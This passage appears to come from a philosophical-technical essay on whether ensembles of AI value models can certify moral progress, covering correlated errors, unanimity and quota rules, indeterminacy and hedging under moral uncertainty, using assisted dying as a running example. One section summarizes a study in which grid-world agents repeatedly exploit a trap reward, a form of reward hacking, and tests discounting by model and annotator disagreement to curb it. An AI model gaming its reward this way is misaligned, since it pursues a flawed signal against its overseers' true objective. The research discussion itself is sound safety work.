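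*Odds Law (2026)* gives a formula for this kind of shrinkage. If the correlation between any two members' votes is $\gamma$, then $n$ members produce a vote share about as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent members. This number never exceeds $1/\gamma$, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. If the formula applies to the ten judges worth 3.51, their correlation is about 0.2, and no number of further judges like them would be worth more than five.

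### When unanimity is too good to be true

Shared errors can also make unanimity less convincing as the ensemble grows. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up in which a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. But there is a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90 percent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

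Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him.

We can repeat the calculation for value models. Suppose each model is right 90 percent of the time, but there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in the labels makes every model approve of a change, whether or not it was progress. The table gives the probability that the change was progress if all the models approve and we started from even odds.

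| Number of models, all approving | Probability of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 60.2% |

Without the flaw in the labels, fifty models that each err independently a tenth of the time would all approve of real progress only about once in 200 tries. So when all fifty approve, there is about an 80 percent chance that the labels are flawed, in which case the models' approval is no evidence of progress.

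The reliability of a majority is also limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more realistic to assume that shared circumstances sometimes mislead everyone. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches the probability that circumstances favor the right answer, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer. If the training data favored the right answer on 80 percent of moral changes, the wrong answer on 15 percent and neither on 5 percent, the majority of a very large ensemble would be right 82.5 percent of the time.

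### Under label noise: separate slips and shared slips

Suppose 60 percent of labelers approve of assisted dying on consideration, and 10 percent of all labels are slips. Then 58 percent of the labels are approvals (54 percent from people who approve and 4 percent from slips by people who don't). The slips shrink the majority but don't reverse it, and this holds for any slip rate below one half, as long as both sides slip equally often. So slips are dangerous mainly when a model has few relevant labels.

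To see how dangerous, suppose a model approves of a change exactly when most of its labels on closely similar cases do. With 25 such labels, it will get the labelers' majority view wrong about 21 percent of the time. (The figure would be 15 percent without any slips, because 25 people drawn from a divided population can be unrepresentative.)

The reliability of a unanimous verdict depends on whether the models share their labels. If five models each learn from their own 25 labels, they all approve 31 percent of the time, all disapprove less than 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise split. Unanimity is then hard to get but very reliable. If all five learn from the same 25 labels, they always agree, and they are all wrong 21 percent of the time.

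If each model had 400 separate labels, it would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time, and the five would almost always agree. So a builder who suspects label noise should usually buy more labels rather than more models. Even then, a unanimous verdict would show only that most labelers approve after consideration, not whether they should.

### Under indeterminacy: no admissible idealization left out

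In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. If admissible idealizations disagree and there is no fact about which is correct, the assumption fails. The models then have no probability $p$ of being right about whether the change was progress, so we can't calculate how likely their unanimous verdict is to be right.

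According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a fact that people construct can satisfy the assumption, as long as it is settled before the vote and doesn't depend on who votes or how. There is presumably such a fact about what people would approve of after any particular idealization. So Condorcet's theorem can still apply to several models of one idealization, even if it can't apply to models of different ones.

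Suppose five models correctly represent five admissible idealizations, and all five rate the later society as better. The later society is then better by those five standards, but the change was determinately progress only if it is also better by every other admissible standard. A single exception rules out determinate progress, however many standards favor the change.

Which models the builder includes therefore matters much more than how many. Wang describes a minimal version of his ensemble with two reward models, and two were enough in the earlier example when they had the most extreme permissible weights. A hundred models with weights near the middle could all agree and still miss a permissible standard that gives a different verdict.

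An epistemicist can also accept a complete ensemble's unanimous verdict as certifying moral progress, because if every candidate standard approves of a change, the correct one does too, whichever it is. She disagrees with the supervaluationist only about cases where the candidate standards conflict.

### Two opposite errors

A builder who doesn't know why her models disagree can make two opposite mistakes, and the same number measures both.

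Suppose that every admissible idealization approves of a change, and that each of five models represents one of them but errs independently 10 percent of the time. The change is determinately progress, but all five models approve of it with a probability of only

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one model errs, and the builder may mistake the error for a dissenting moral standard, treating noise as indeterminacy.

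Now suppose the models make no errors, but 10 percent of a very large set of admissible idealizations reject the change. If the builder picks five idealizations from the set at random, the probability that none of them rejects the change is again $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. In those cases all her models approve, and the change appears to be determinate progress when its status is indeterminate.

| Number of members | All approve | Change is determinate progress, members err: false split | Members never err, 10% of idealizations dissent: false certificate |
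|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Adding members improves the test if disagreement reflects indeterminacy but worsens it if disagreement is noise. If 10 percent of idealizations dissented, the builder would need 29 members to bring the risk of a false certificate below 5 percent, and if only 1 percent dissented, 299. But if 29 members each erred 10 percent of the time, the test would miss 95 percent of determinate progress.

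She can't tell which situation she is in by counting votes. A 4–1 vote, for instance, has a 33 percent probability in both. To find out, she would have to retrain the dissenting model with new seeds.

Real ensembles could have both problems at once. If 10 percent of idealizations dissent and each model errs 10 percent of the time, a randomly chosen model approves with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$. All five models approve 37 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if no idealization dissents. Unanimous approval from five such models therefore raises by a factor of only 1.6 the odds that the change was determinately progress rather than one that 10 percent of idealizations reject. With twenty models the factor would be 6.4, but they would unanimously approve a determinate improvement only 12 percent of the time.

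These figures assume random sampling, but it is unclear what a random sample of idealizations would be, because someone would first have to decide how much weight each one gets. A builder is likely to choose the idealizations she finds easiest to construct, and these may all resemble her own outlook. Her chance of missing one that rejects the change could then be close to 100 percent, however many she includes. She would do better to look for the admissible idealization most likely to reject the change and include it in the ensemble.

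### An 80 percent quota

An obvious fix is to let a change pass if at least 80 percent of the models approve. With five models that each err 10 percent of the time, determinate progress would then pass 92 percent of the time instead of 59 percent. With twenty models, the pass rate would rise from 12 percent to 96 percent.

The quota increases the other error by the same amount. If the models never err but 10 percent of idealizations dissent, a random sample of five would produce a false certificate 92 percent of the time, and a sample of twenty 96 percent. The quota treats a small minority as noise, so it doesn't help the builder tell noise from dissent.

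It also causes trouble when we combine certificates. Suppose a society makes four reforms, and five models judge whether each was progress.

| | Assisted dying | Paying kidney donors | Closing zoos | Voting at 16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
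| Model 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Share saying yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The first two reforms each get a certificate, but only models 3, 4 and 5, or 60 percent, classify both as progress. The test therefore certifies each claim but not their conjunction. Majority voting failed in the same way in the earlier example with these two reforms.

The result is worse when all four reforms are considered together. Each is certified as progress, but according to 80 percent of the models, not all four were progress. That claim is therefore certified too, and the five certified claims cannot all be true.

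List and colleagues give a condition for avoiding such contradictions. Let $k$ be the number of claims in the largest set that is contradictory as a whole but would be consistent if any one claim were dropped. Any quota above $(k-1)/k$ prevents these contradictions. If $k$ contradictory claims all met that quota, at least one member would have accepted all of them, which can't happen because each member's own verdicts are consistent.

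For two reforms and the denial that both were progress, $k$ is 3, and any quota above two thirds is safe. For four reforms and the matching denial, $k$ is 5 and the quota must exceed 80 percent, which means unanimity in an ensemble of five. For ten reforms, it must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. A history of moral change contains many more than ten reforms, so the safe quota comes close to 100 percent. Even a safe quota can certify claims without certifying what follows from them. Only a quota of 100 percent, which is supervaluationism, always avoids this.

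A fixed percentage is also the wrong rule for fallible estimates. Votes of 4–1 and 80–20 both meet the quota, but their margins are 3 and 60. List questions whether, as a matter of evidence, special majorities should be defined by a proportion, and he derives an alternative from Condorcet's model that requires a fixed margin. The builder should therefore look at the margin if the members are estimates. If they are standards, she shouldn't let any number of them outvote another.

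### Majorities within idealizations, unanimity across them

A better repair treats errors and standards separately. The builder trains five models for each of five idealizations, as in the nested design described earlier. She takes a majority vote among the models of each idealization and certifies the change as progress only if all five majority verdicts are favorable.

This makes sense because questions within a single idealization have right answers, so a majority vote can correct errors about them. Disagreement between idealizations may be real rather than the result of error, so a majority doesn't overrule a minority there.

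If each model errs independently 10 percent of the time, three or more of the five models for an idealization are right with probability

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9^4)(0.1) + 10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) \approx 0.991.$$

The change gets a certificate if all five idealizations approve of it, which has a probability of $0.991^5$, or about 96 percent. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for the same 25 models.

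| Rule | All five idealizations approve: certificate | One idealization dissents: false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 models must approve | 7% | almost 0% |
| At least 80% of the 25 must approve | 97% | 26% |
| Majority within each idealization, then unanimity | 96% | 0.8% |

The 80 percent quota passes determinate progress about as often as the two-stage rule, but it is about thirty times as likely to pass a change that one idealization rejects. The five models of that idealization make up exactly 20 percent of the ensemble, so a single error among them can let the change pass.

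The two-stage rule also gives the builder a sensible way to add members. Adding models to each idealization reduces the effect of errors, and using nine instead of five raises the 96 percent to above 99. Adding idealizations reduces the risk of missing a dissenter but makes a false split more likely. With twenty idealizations and five models each, the 96 percent falls to 84, though training seven models for each brings it back to about 95.

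All this assumes the errors are independent, which they probably won't be. If the five models of an idealization always make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them corrects nothing, and the figure falls back to 59 percent. If each idealization has a 5 percent chance of having labels that mislead all five of its models, and the models otherwise err independently, the figure is about 74 percent. The builder can reduce the dependence by giving the models separate labelers and different base models, but the studies of AI judges suggest that much of it would remain.

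The majority vote also assumes that each model is right more often than not. This is most doubtful for the idealizations furthest from ordinary opinion, such as the views people would reach after years of argument, because good labels for them are hard to get. If the models of such an idealization were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five would be right 32 percent of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, adding more such models would make the majority even less likely to be right.

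Finally, the builder has to identify the idealizations correctly, since voting cannot do this for her. If she leaves out the only idealization that gives a dissenting verdict, the change will still get a certificate 96 percent of the time. If she includes an inadmissible one that gives a dissenting verdict, such as the views of people who have watched a film full of lies about the law, genuine progress will almost never get a certificate.

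### The three–two split

In the original example, three models rank the society with assisted dying higher, by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and two rank it lower, by 0.4 and 1.1.

Under model uncertainty, a three-to-two vote for progress is only as strong as one model's approval, because the margin is one vote. If each model were right 90 percent of the time, progress would be 90 percent likely. But five independent models that accurate would split three to two, in either direction, only 8 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for models that are right 60 percent of the time. The close vote is therefore a reason to think that the models are poor judges of this question, and a figure nearer 60 percent is more sensible.

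The leads have a standard deviation of about 0.9, which allows a rough check on label noise. If the models learned from separate labels and differed only by chance, the leads would vary this much with about five relevant labels per model. With 25 labels each, the standard deviation would be about 0.4. So if the builder knows that each model saw hundreds of relevant comparisons, random labeling errors are unlikely to explain the spread, although five leads are too few to rule them out.

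If the five models represent five admissible idealizations, a single correct dissent makes the question indeterminate. Two models dissent here, so the change is determinately progress only if both are wrong. That is unlikely but possible, since five models that each err 10 percent of the time produce two or more errors in 8 percent of cases.

The two-stage rule would help with this last question. Suppose the builder trains four more models for each idealization, and four of the five models for model 4's idealization approve. Model 4's original dissent, a lead of −0.4, then looks like an error. If all five models for model 5's idealization disapprove, the change still gets no certificate, but the builder has good reason to think the remaining disagreement isn't training noise. If a majority of those five approve instead, and the other three idealizations still approve, the change gets the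 certificate it didn't get under the original test.

### Why "not certified" doesn't mean "not progress"

The unanimity test counts a change as progress "if and only if" every member approves. That phrase defines when a change passes the test, so failing doesn't show that the change wasn't progress. A change can fail because a model misjudged real progress, because the change was no improvement, or because there is no determinate answer.

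Suppose a society has made 100 changes, of which 60 were determinately progress, 20 were determinately decline, and 20 were indeterminate, with half of all admissible idealizations on each side. The builder picks five idealizations at random for each change and trains one model for each. Each model errs independently 10 percent of the time. On average, the test would give these results:

| True status | Counts as progress | Counts as decline | Unclassified |
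|---|---|---|---|
| 60 progress | 35.4 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| 20 decline | 0.0 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 20 indeterminate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 18.8 |

About 98 percent of the changes certified as progress were determinately progress, but so were nearly half of the unclassified ones. A historian who listed the unclassified changes as failures would be wrong about 25 of them and would have no grounds for a verdict on 19 more.

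Even with perfect models and a complete ensemble, the absence of a certificate would show only that the change wasn't determinately progress. A change is determinately *not* progress when it isn't an improvement by any admissible standard. Assisted dying doesn't meet that condition in the example, since three of the five models rank the later society higher.

If the society repealed its law on assisted dying, two models would approve and three would object, so the repeal wouldn't be certified as progress either. Anyone who treats the missing certificate as an argument against the law has to accept the same argument against repealing it.

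### When a certificate records only present agreement

A unanimous verdict can also accurately predict what people approve of without showing moral progress. Suppose all five models learned from people alive today, most of whom approve of assisted dying. With enough labels, all five will rank a society with assisted dying above one without it, as most of those people would. But if the models had been trained the same way two generations earlier, on labels from those people's grandparents, all five would have ranked the society with assisted dying lower. The same test would therefore have counted the introduction of assisted dying as decline then and as progress now.

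The two results can't both be correct unless "progress" means different things at the two dates. If it does, and each generation's certificate is correct by its own standards, then any change that won over nearly everyone would count as progress, including the changes for the worse that the test was supposed to identify.

Present-day labels also bias the test in favour of whatever changes led to the present. Condorcet's formula gives approvals and dissents equal weight, on the assumption that a model is equally likely to be right whether or not the change was progress. List notes that his results about margins may not hold without this symmetry.

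Suppose each model approves of 98 percent of the changes that were progress, but also of 60 percent of the other changes, because people have grown used to them. If the odds start even, five independent approvals raise the probability of progress to 92 percent, compared with 99.998 percent in the symmetric case. A dissent shifts the odds much more than an approval does. It divides them by 20, because each model rejects only 2 percent of real progress but 40 percent of other changes. After a 4–1 vote in favor, the probability of progress would be about 26 percent, down from 50 percent before the vote.

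A builder could add models trained on the grandparents' labels so that a unanimous verdict reflects more than present opinion, but this would deny a certificate to many reforms that people made precisely because earlier opinion was wrong. The grandparents had grown used to their own practices, and their labels are no closer to an idealized opinion than new ones. The builder needs to know whether people of either generation would keep their opinion of assisted dying if they had the relevant facts and had seriously considered the other side's reasons, and neither set of labels contains that information.

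## What should be done when the models split?

A historian can leave a past change unclassified when value models disagree about it, but a parliament considering a law on assisted dying has to either pass it or keep the existing law. An AI system that uses value models to choose its actions also has to do something, even if it only asks a person. What the parliament or the AI system should do depends on why the models disagree.

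If careless labels caused the split, people should answer the disputed comparisons again. This is usually cheap, and the builder can then retrain the models before anyone relies on them.

If the models learned too little, more evidence would help, but gathering it takes time and money. Suppose the law has a value of 10 units if it improves society and −10 if it makes society worse, and parliament thinks an improvement is 60 percent likely. Passing the law now has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. If parliament could first learn from a study whether the law would improve society, it would pass the law only in that case, and the expected value would rise to $0.6\times10=6$. The study is therefore worth up to 4 units.

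If the question is indeterminate, the study cannot help answer it, because there is no verdict to find. Parliament may still want to know whether the law's safeguards would work, because that can matter by every admissible standard.

### Hedging between moral theories

A decision-maker who can't wait for more evidence can hedge. The best-known way is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted total mentioned earlier. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe it using a framework from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*. If theory $t$ gives action $a$ the score $t(a)$ and the decision-maker has credence $c(t)$ in that theory, the action's total is

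$$\sum_t c(t)\,t(a).$$

This lets her take account of a theory she thinks is probably false. If she is 80 percent confident that a practice is harmless, she may still avoid it if it is seriously wrong under the remaining theories and she would lose little by giving it up.

The best-known objection to this method is that it needs a common scale. Horton says that every view based on expected value faces the problem of comparing different theories' values. In the three–two split, with equal credence in the five models, doubling the scale of the fifth would move the average lead from 0.16 to −0.06, reversing the decision without changing any model's ranking. The objection has little force for models that differ only in their seeds, because their leads all estimate the same quantity, the log-odds that a labeler prefers the later society. It has more force when a utilitarian model is combined with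 a model built around rights, because their leads don't estimate a shared quantity.

Even with a common scale, a theory with very little support can dominate the result. If theories with 99 percent of the credence score the law at +1, and a theory with 1 percent scores it at −1,000, the weighted total is about −9. Szabo and Modgil call such outcomes fanatical. They note that a theory with an absolute prohibition, such as one on torture, may assign much larger numbers than a theory that only counts consequences.

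Hedging can also reject an option that ranks higher under every theory if the credence in each theory depends on the action being evaluated. Szabo and Modgil imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. It can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they argue that it should trust utilitarianism less when evaluating that option. Suppose the insulin scores 10 and the patient 9 under utilitarianism, while they score 2 and 1 under a rule-based theory. With equal credences, the insulin's total is 6 and the patient's is 5. If the credence in utilitarianism falls to 10 percent for the insulin only, the insulin's total drops to 2.8, below the patient's, even though the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group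 reverses when we combine the groups, and don't think it necessarily counts against the method.

### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Someone can know every relevant fact and still lack guidance. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes a person who remembers exactly what she said to Mary at a party about voting for her. Her words were ambiguous and she was fairly drunk, so it was a borderline case of promising. If she ought to vote for Mary only if she promised, it is indeterminate whether she ought to. Williams looks for a theory of the "decision ought" that would give her advice she can act on. He also discusses a person who must take a bag of goods to either an arts charity or a homeless charity, when there is no fact about how much art is worth a night's shelter. The choice between patients' control and their protection may be indeterminate in the same way.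 Williams sorts the possible theories into three categories and picks the most promising in each.

**Ordinary uncertainty.** On these theories, indeterminacy makes us uncertain in the usual way, so the usual advice about uncertainty applies. Epistemicism is the obvious basis for this, but Williams thinks it fits morality badly. In Williamson's version, we don't know a vague word's exact boundary because the boundary would move if people used the word slightly differently. "Permissible" doesn't seem to work that way. If another community applied the word to different acts, we would think they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that they meant something else by it.

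Williams prefers a theory that he developed with Elizabeth Barnes and that Barnes and Ross Cameron applied to the future. On this theory, indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world, and we can be uncertain about matters that are indeterminate. For example, it may not yet be settled whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, but we can still think they probably won't.

Moral indeterminacy wouldn't automatically justify hedging. Williams thinks we should hedge when we are uncertain about facts, but not when we are uncertain about what has value. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't, and it is a borderline case of meeting that condition. If we treat this as factual uncertainty and consider both possibilities equally likely, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so we should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. If we treat it as uncertainty about value,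 he would leave it out of the calculation, and we wouldn't know which option to prefer. He leans toward the factual interpretation but knows of no compelling argument for it.

**Nonclassical theories of truth** treat an indeterminate claim as neither true nor false, both true and false, or true to some degree. A choice that depends on such a claim may still be determinate. Williams illustrates how the theories differ with a bowerbird that values blue things and can get either one blue object or two borderline blue ones. Suppose the bird counts an object only if it is true that the object is blue. The borderline pair then adds nothing if borderline claims are neither true nor false, and two if they are both true and false. If each object is instead blue to degree 0.6, the pair adds 1.2 and beats the single blue object, but if each is blue to degree 0.4, the pair adds only 0.8 and loses.

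This trick doesn't easily extend to indeterminacy about how to weigh different values. For those cases, we could permit any option unless it is true that the option is wrong. But if someone has promised the bird something blue and can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, this rule permits both, although the spoon is clearly the better way to keep the promise. Williams therefore prefers to use degrees of truth, and advises choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree.

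If a claim's degree of truth is the share of admissible standards on which it is true, following this advice would mean passing the assisted-dying law, by three standards to two. The decision is then a majority vote among standards, so a builder could change the result by adding near-copies of one of them.

**Making up one's mind.** The last category keeps classical logic. One standard is correct, but it is indeterminate which one. Williams holds that a choice is then permissible if it isn't determinately wrong, so parliament may pass the law or reject it. A critic who says parliament chose wrongly has to take a side on the indeterminate question, with no better basis than parliament had.

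Williams thinks the person choosing must do more than flip a coin. She has to judge, for instance, that what she said to Mary was a promise, and stick to that judgment in similar cases. Otherwise she could make a series of permissible choices that leave her worse off. In the earlier example, legalizing assisted dying changed a society's scores for control and protection from 5 and 7 to 8 and 4. Suppose parliament passes the law and later replaces it with an arrangement that scores 4.8 and 6.8. Each step is an improvement under some permissible weights, but society ends up worse off on both values than at the start.

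Williams admits that such judgments should make people uneasy, because they could just as easily have gone the other way. This also explains the choice between the spoon and the fork. Both are permissible, but a moral person prefers a reliable way to do right when she has one.

### Permissible preferences

Real decisions can involve both ignorance and indeterminacy, and Williams leaves combining the two to future work. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose a view meant to cover both. They object that the main theories of choice under uncertainty about values demand too much and leave no room for good acts that go beyond duty. They also say that these theories can't be applied to someone who has some credence in an indeterminate theory. On their view, an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible preferences.

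To apply this to the assisted-dying law, suppose again that any weight on control from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. The new law scores 8 for control, and for protection it scores 6 if the safeguards work and 2 if they fail. The existing law scores 5 for control and 7 for protection. The table gives the new law's expected lead at weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

| Chance that the safeguards work | Lead if control has weight 0.4 | Lead if control has weight 0.6 | What parliament may do |
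|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.56 | −0.04 | Keep the existing law |
| 50% | −0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1.24 | Pass the new law |

Research on the safeguards could therefore settle what parliament should do without resolving how much control matters. Under this view, parliament also doesn't have to average the weights, so it needn't decide how likely each one is to be correct. But it does need to know which preferences are permissible, and people who disagree about assisted dying may disagree about that too.

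### Should an AI system settle hard choices itself?

People sometimes settle a hard choice by committing to one of the options. Wang agrees with the philosopher Ruth Chang that deliberation can give a person a preference she didn't have before, even if she learns nothing new. If Sartre's student thinks hard and decides to join the Free French, he makes himself into someone who puts the fight first. He could also decide by flipping a coin, but that wouldn't change what he cares about.

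Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents revise their own objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. He also doubts that we should want agents to have this ability. Such an agent might adopt objectives that conflict with ours, and its decisions could become even harder to explain. Some trade-offs between values may also be for people to make, even if an AI system could make them.

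The alternatives have drawbacks too. Chang favors referring hard choices to a person, but a self-driving car may face too many of them, too quickly, for that. The system could choose at random, which is fast, takes little computation, and is perhaps fairer. But Wang, who doesn't reach a verdict, points out that randomizing breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. If we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, that would be a reason to let them settle those choices themselves.

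A builder might try to imitate commitment by deleting the models that disapprove of the law once parliament has passed it. The remaining models would approve of it unanimously, but only because she had built parliament's decision into the ensemble, so their agreement would be no evidence that the law was progress.

### Penalties for disagreement

Engineers often use a simpler rule, which is to lower an option's score when the models disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this approach pessimism and notes that earlier work has used ensembles of reward models for it. If $\mu$ is the average of the models' scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a common version gives the option a score of

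$$\mu-k\sigma,$$

where the builder chooses $k$. A larger $k$ makes the system more cautious. *RewardUQ* (2026), which gives formulas for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, warns that the arbitrary constant in reward models' scores can make $\sigma$ misleadingly large unless training controls for it.

The penalty makes sense if disagreement is a sign that the models may be overrating an option. If each model instead correctly represents a different admissible idealization, there is no error to guard against. Suppose five such models score three proposals relative to the existing law, which scores 0, and the builder sets $k$ to 2.

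| Proposal | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad assisted-dying law | 3, 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1.4 | 2.19 | −2.98 |
| Law with strict safeguards | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1.79 | 0.62 |
| Better pain relief only | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

The system would keep the existing law rather than adopt the broad one, although neither is determinately better. If the broad law were already in force, the system would keep that instead. The penalty therefore favors whatever is already in place.

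The system would also choose better pain relief over the law with strict safeguards, even though all five models rank that law higher, because the standard deviation doesn't distinguish strong support from opposition. Four very high scores and one modest one produce a large penalty, even when the modest score is the highest that model gives any option.

More data would normally shrink a penalty for disagreement that came from ignorance, but it wouldn't remove one that came from differences between people's idealized values. The system would therefore keep avoiding the options on which those values differ. That may be wise if a decision is irreversible, but the builder should then defend it as a moral policy, because it doesn't correct a mistake.

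### A system that measures both kinds of disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures disagreement between models separately from disagreement between annotators. The system has five estimators of an action's long-term value, and their standard deviation is $\sigma_m$. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward, and the standard deviation of their ratings is $\sigma_h$. With the settings in the main experiments, an action with an average estimated value of $\mu$ gets the score

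$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}.$$

Singha tested the system on agents that move around a grid. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. Entering a trap earns 4 points but works against the agent's true objective, so an agent that keeps returning to the trap is exploiting a flaw in its reward. The table compares versions of the system on the smallest grid.

| Version | Average trap visits |
|---|---|
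| Neither kind of disagreement measured | 16.2 |
| Both measured, but no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

On the largest grid, Singha reports that trap visits fell from about 4,290 with a standard learning method to 274, a 93.6 percent reduction. Elsewhere the paper gives counts of 141 and 10 for a grid of the same size, which also show a large reduction but are hard to reconcile with the first pair. Singha also reports that the gap between the observed and true reward fell to 3.2, but the average rewards listed, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

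The annotators are a bigger limitation. Singha programmed one of them to be five times as noisy in traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement helped reveal the traps by design. The experiment can't show whether disagreement among real people would also help reveal them.

The system measures the two kinds of disagreement separately but then adds them together and responds to both in the same way. If annotators firmly disagreed about assisted dying, their disagreement would lower its score just as random errors would. For actions with negative values, disagreement raises the score instead, which makes bad actions look better. An action worth −4 scores −4 without disagreement, but −1 if the two standard deviations add up to 3. Singha's proof that disagreement lowers the score covers only positive values.

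A builder with both measurements could collect more data where the models disagree, and ask annotators for their reasons where the annotators disagree.

### When one can't tell whether there is an answer

Parliament will rarely know whether a question is indeterminate. In the earlier example, a conclusive study was worth up to 4 units if the question had an answer. If parliament sees only a 25 percent chance of that, the study is worth up to about 1 unit. A cheap study could still be worthwhile, even for people who strongly suspect that the question has no answer.

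One could argue that the distinction then makes little practical difference. Williams says that if indeterminacy just makes us uncertain, it is unclear why the source of our uncertainty should matter, any more than it matters whether it came from a poor memory or an unreliable witness. Evidence is not always more useful in one case than the other, either. If epistemicists are right and nobody can ever discover the correct standard, studying it is as useless as it would be if no standard were correct, and Parliament has to choose in both cases.

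Williams replies that people who know there is no fact of the matter have no reason to wonder about the answer or look for evidence of it. This reply is weaker when people don't know whether there is a fact.

A stronger reply is available when the standards differ on how much is at stake. Suppose that, on a common scale, three standards score the law at +1 and two score it at −10. If exactly one standard is correct and all five are equally likely to be correct, the law's expected value is −3.4, and a parliament that hedges should reject it. If all five are admissible and it is indeterminate which is correct, Williams's theory of making up one's mind permits parliament to pass the law, because passing it isn't determinately wrong. His preferred theory of degrees would favor passing it, if a claim's degree of truth is the share of standards on which it is true.

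Parliament could pass the law for a trial period and review it later. If the question has an answer, the trial gives people time to look for it, and if it doesn't, they can still decide differently. But a trial isn't neutral, because some patients will die under the law before the review.
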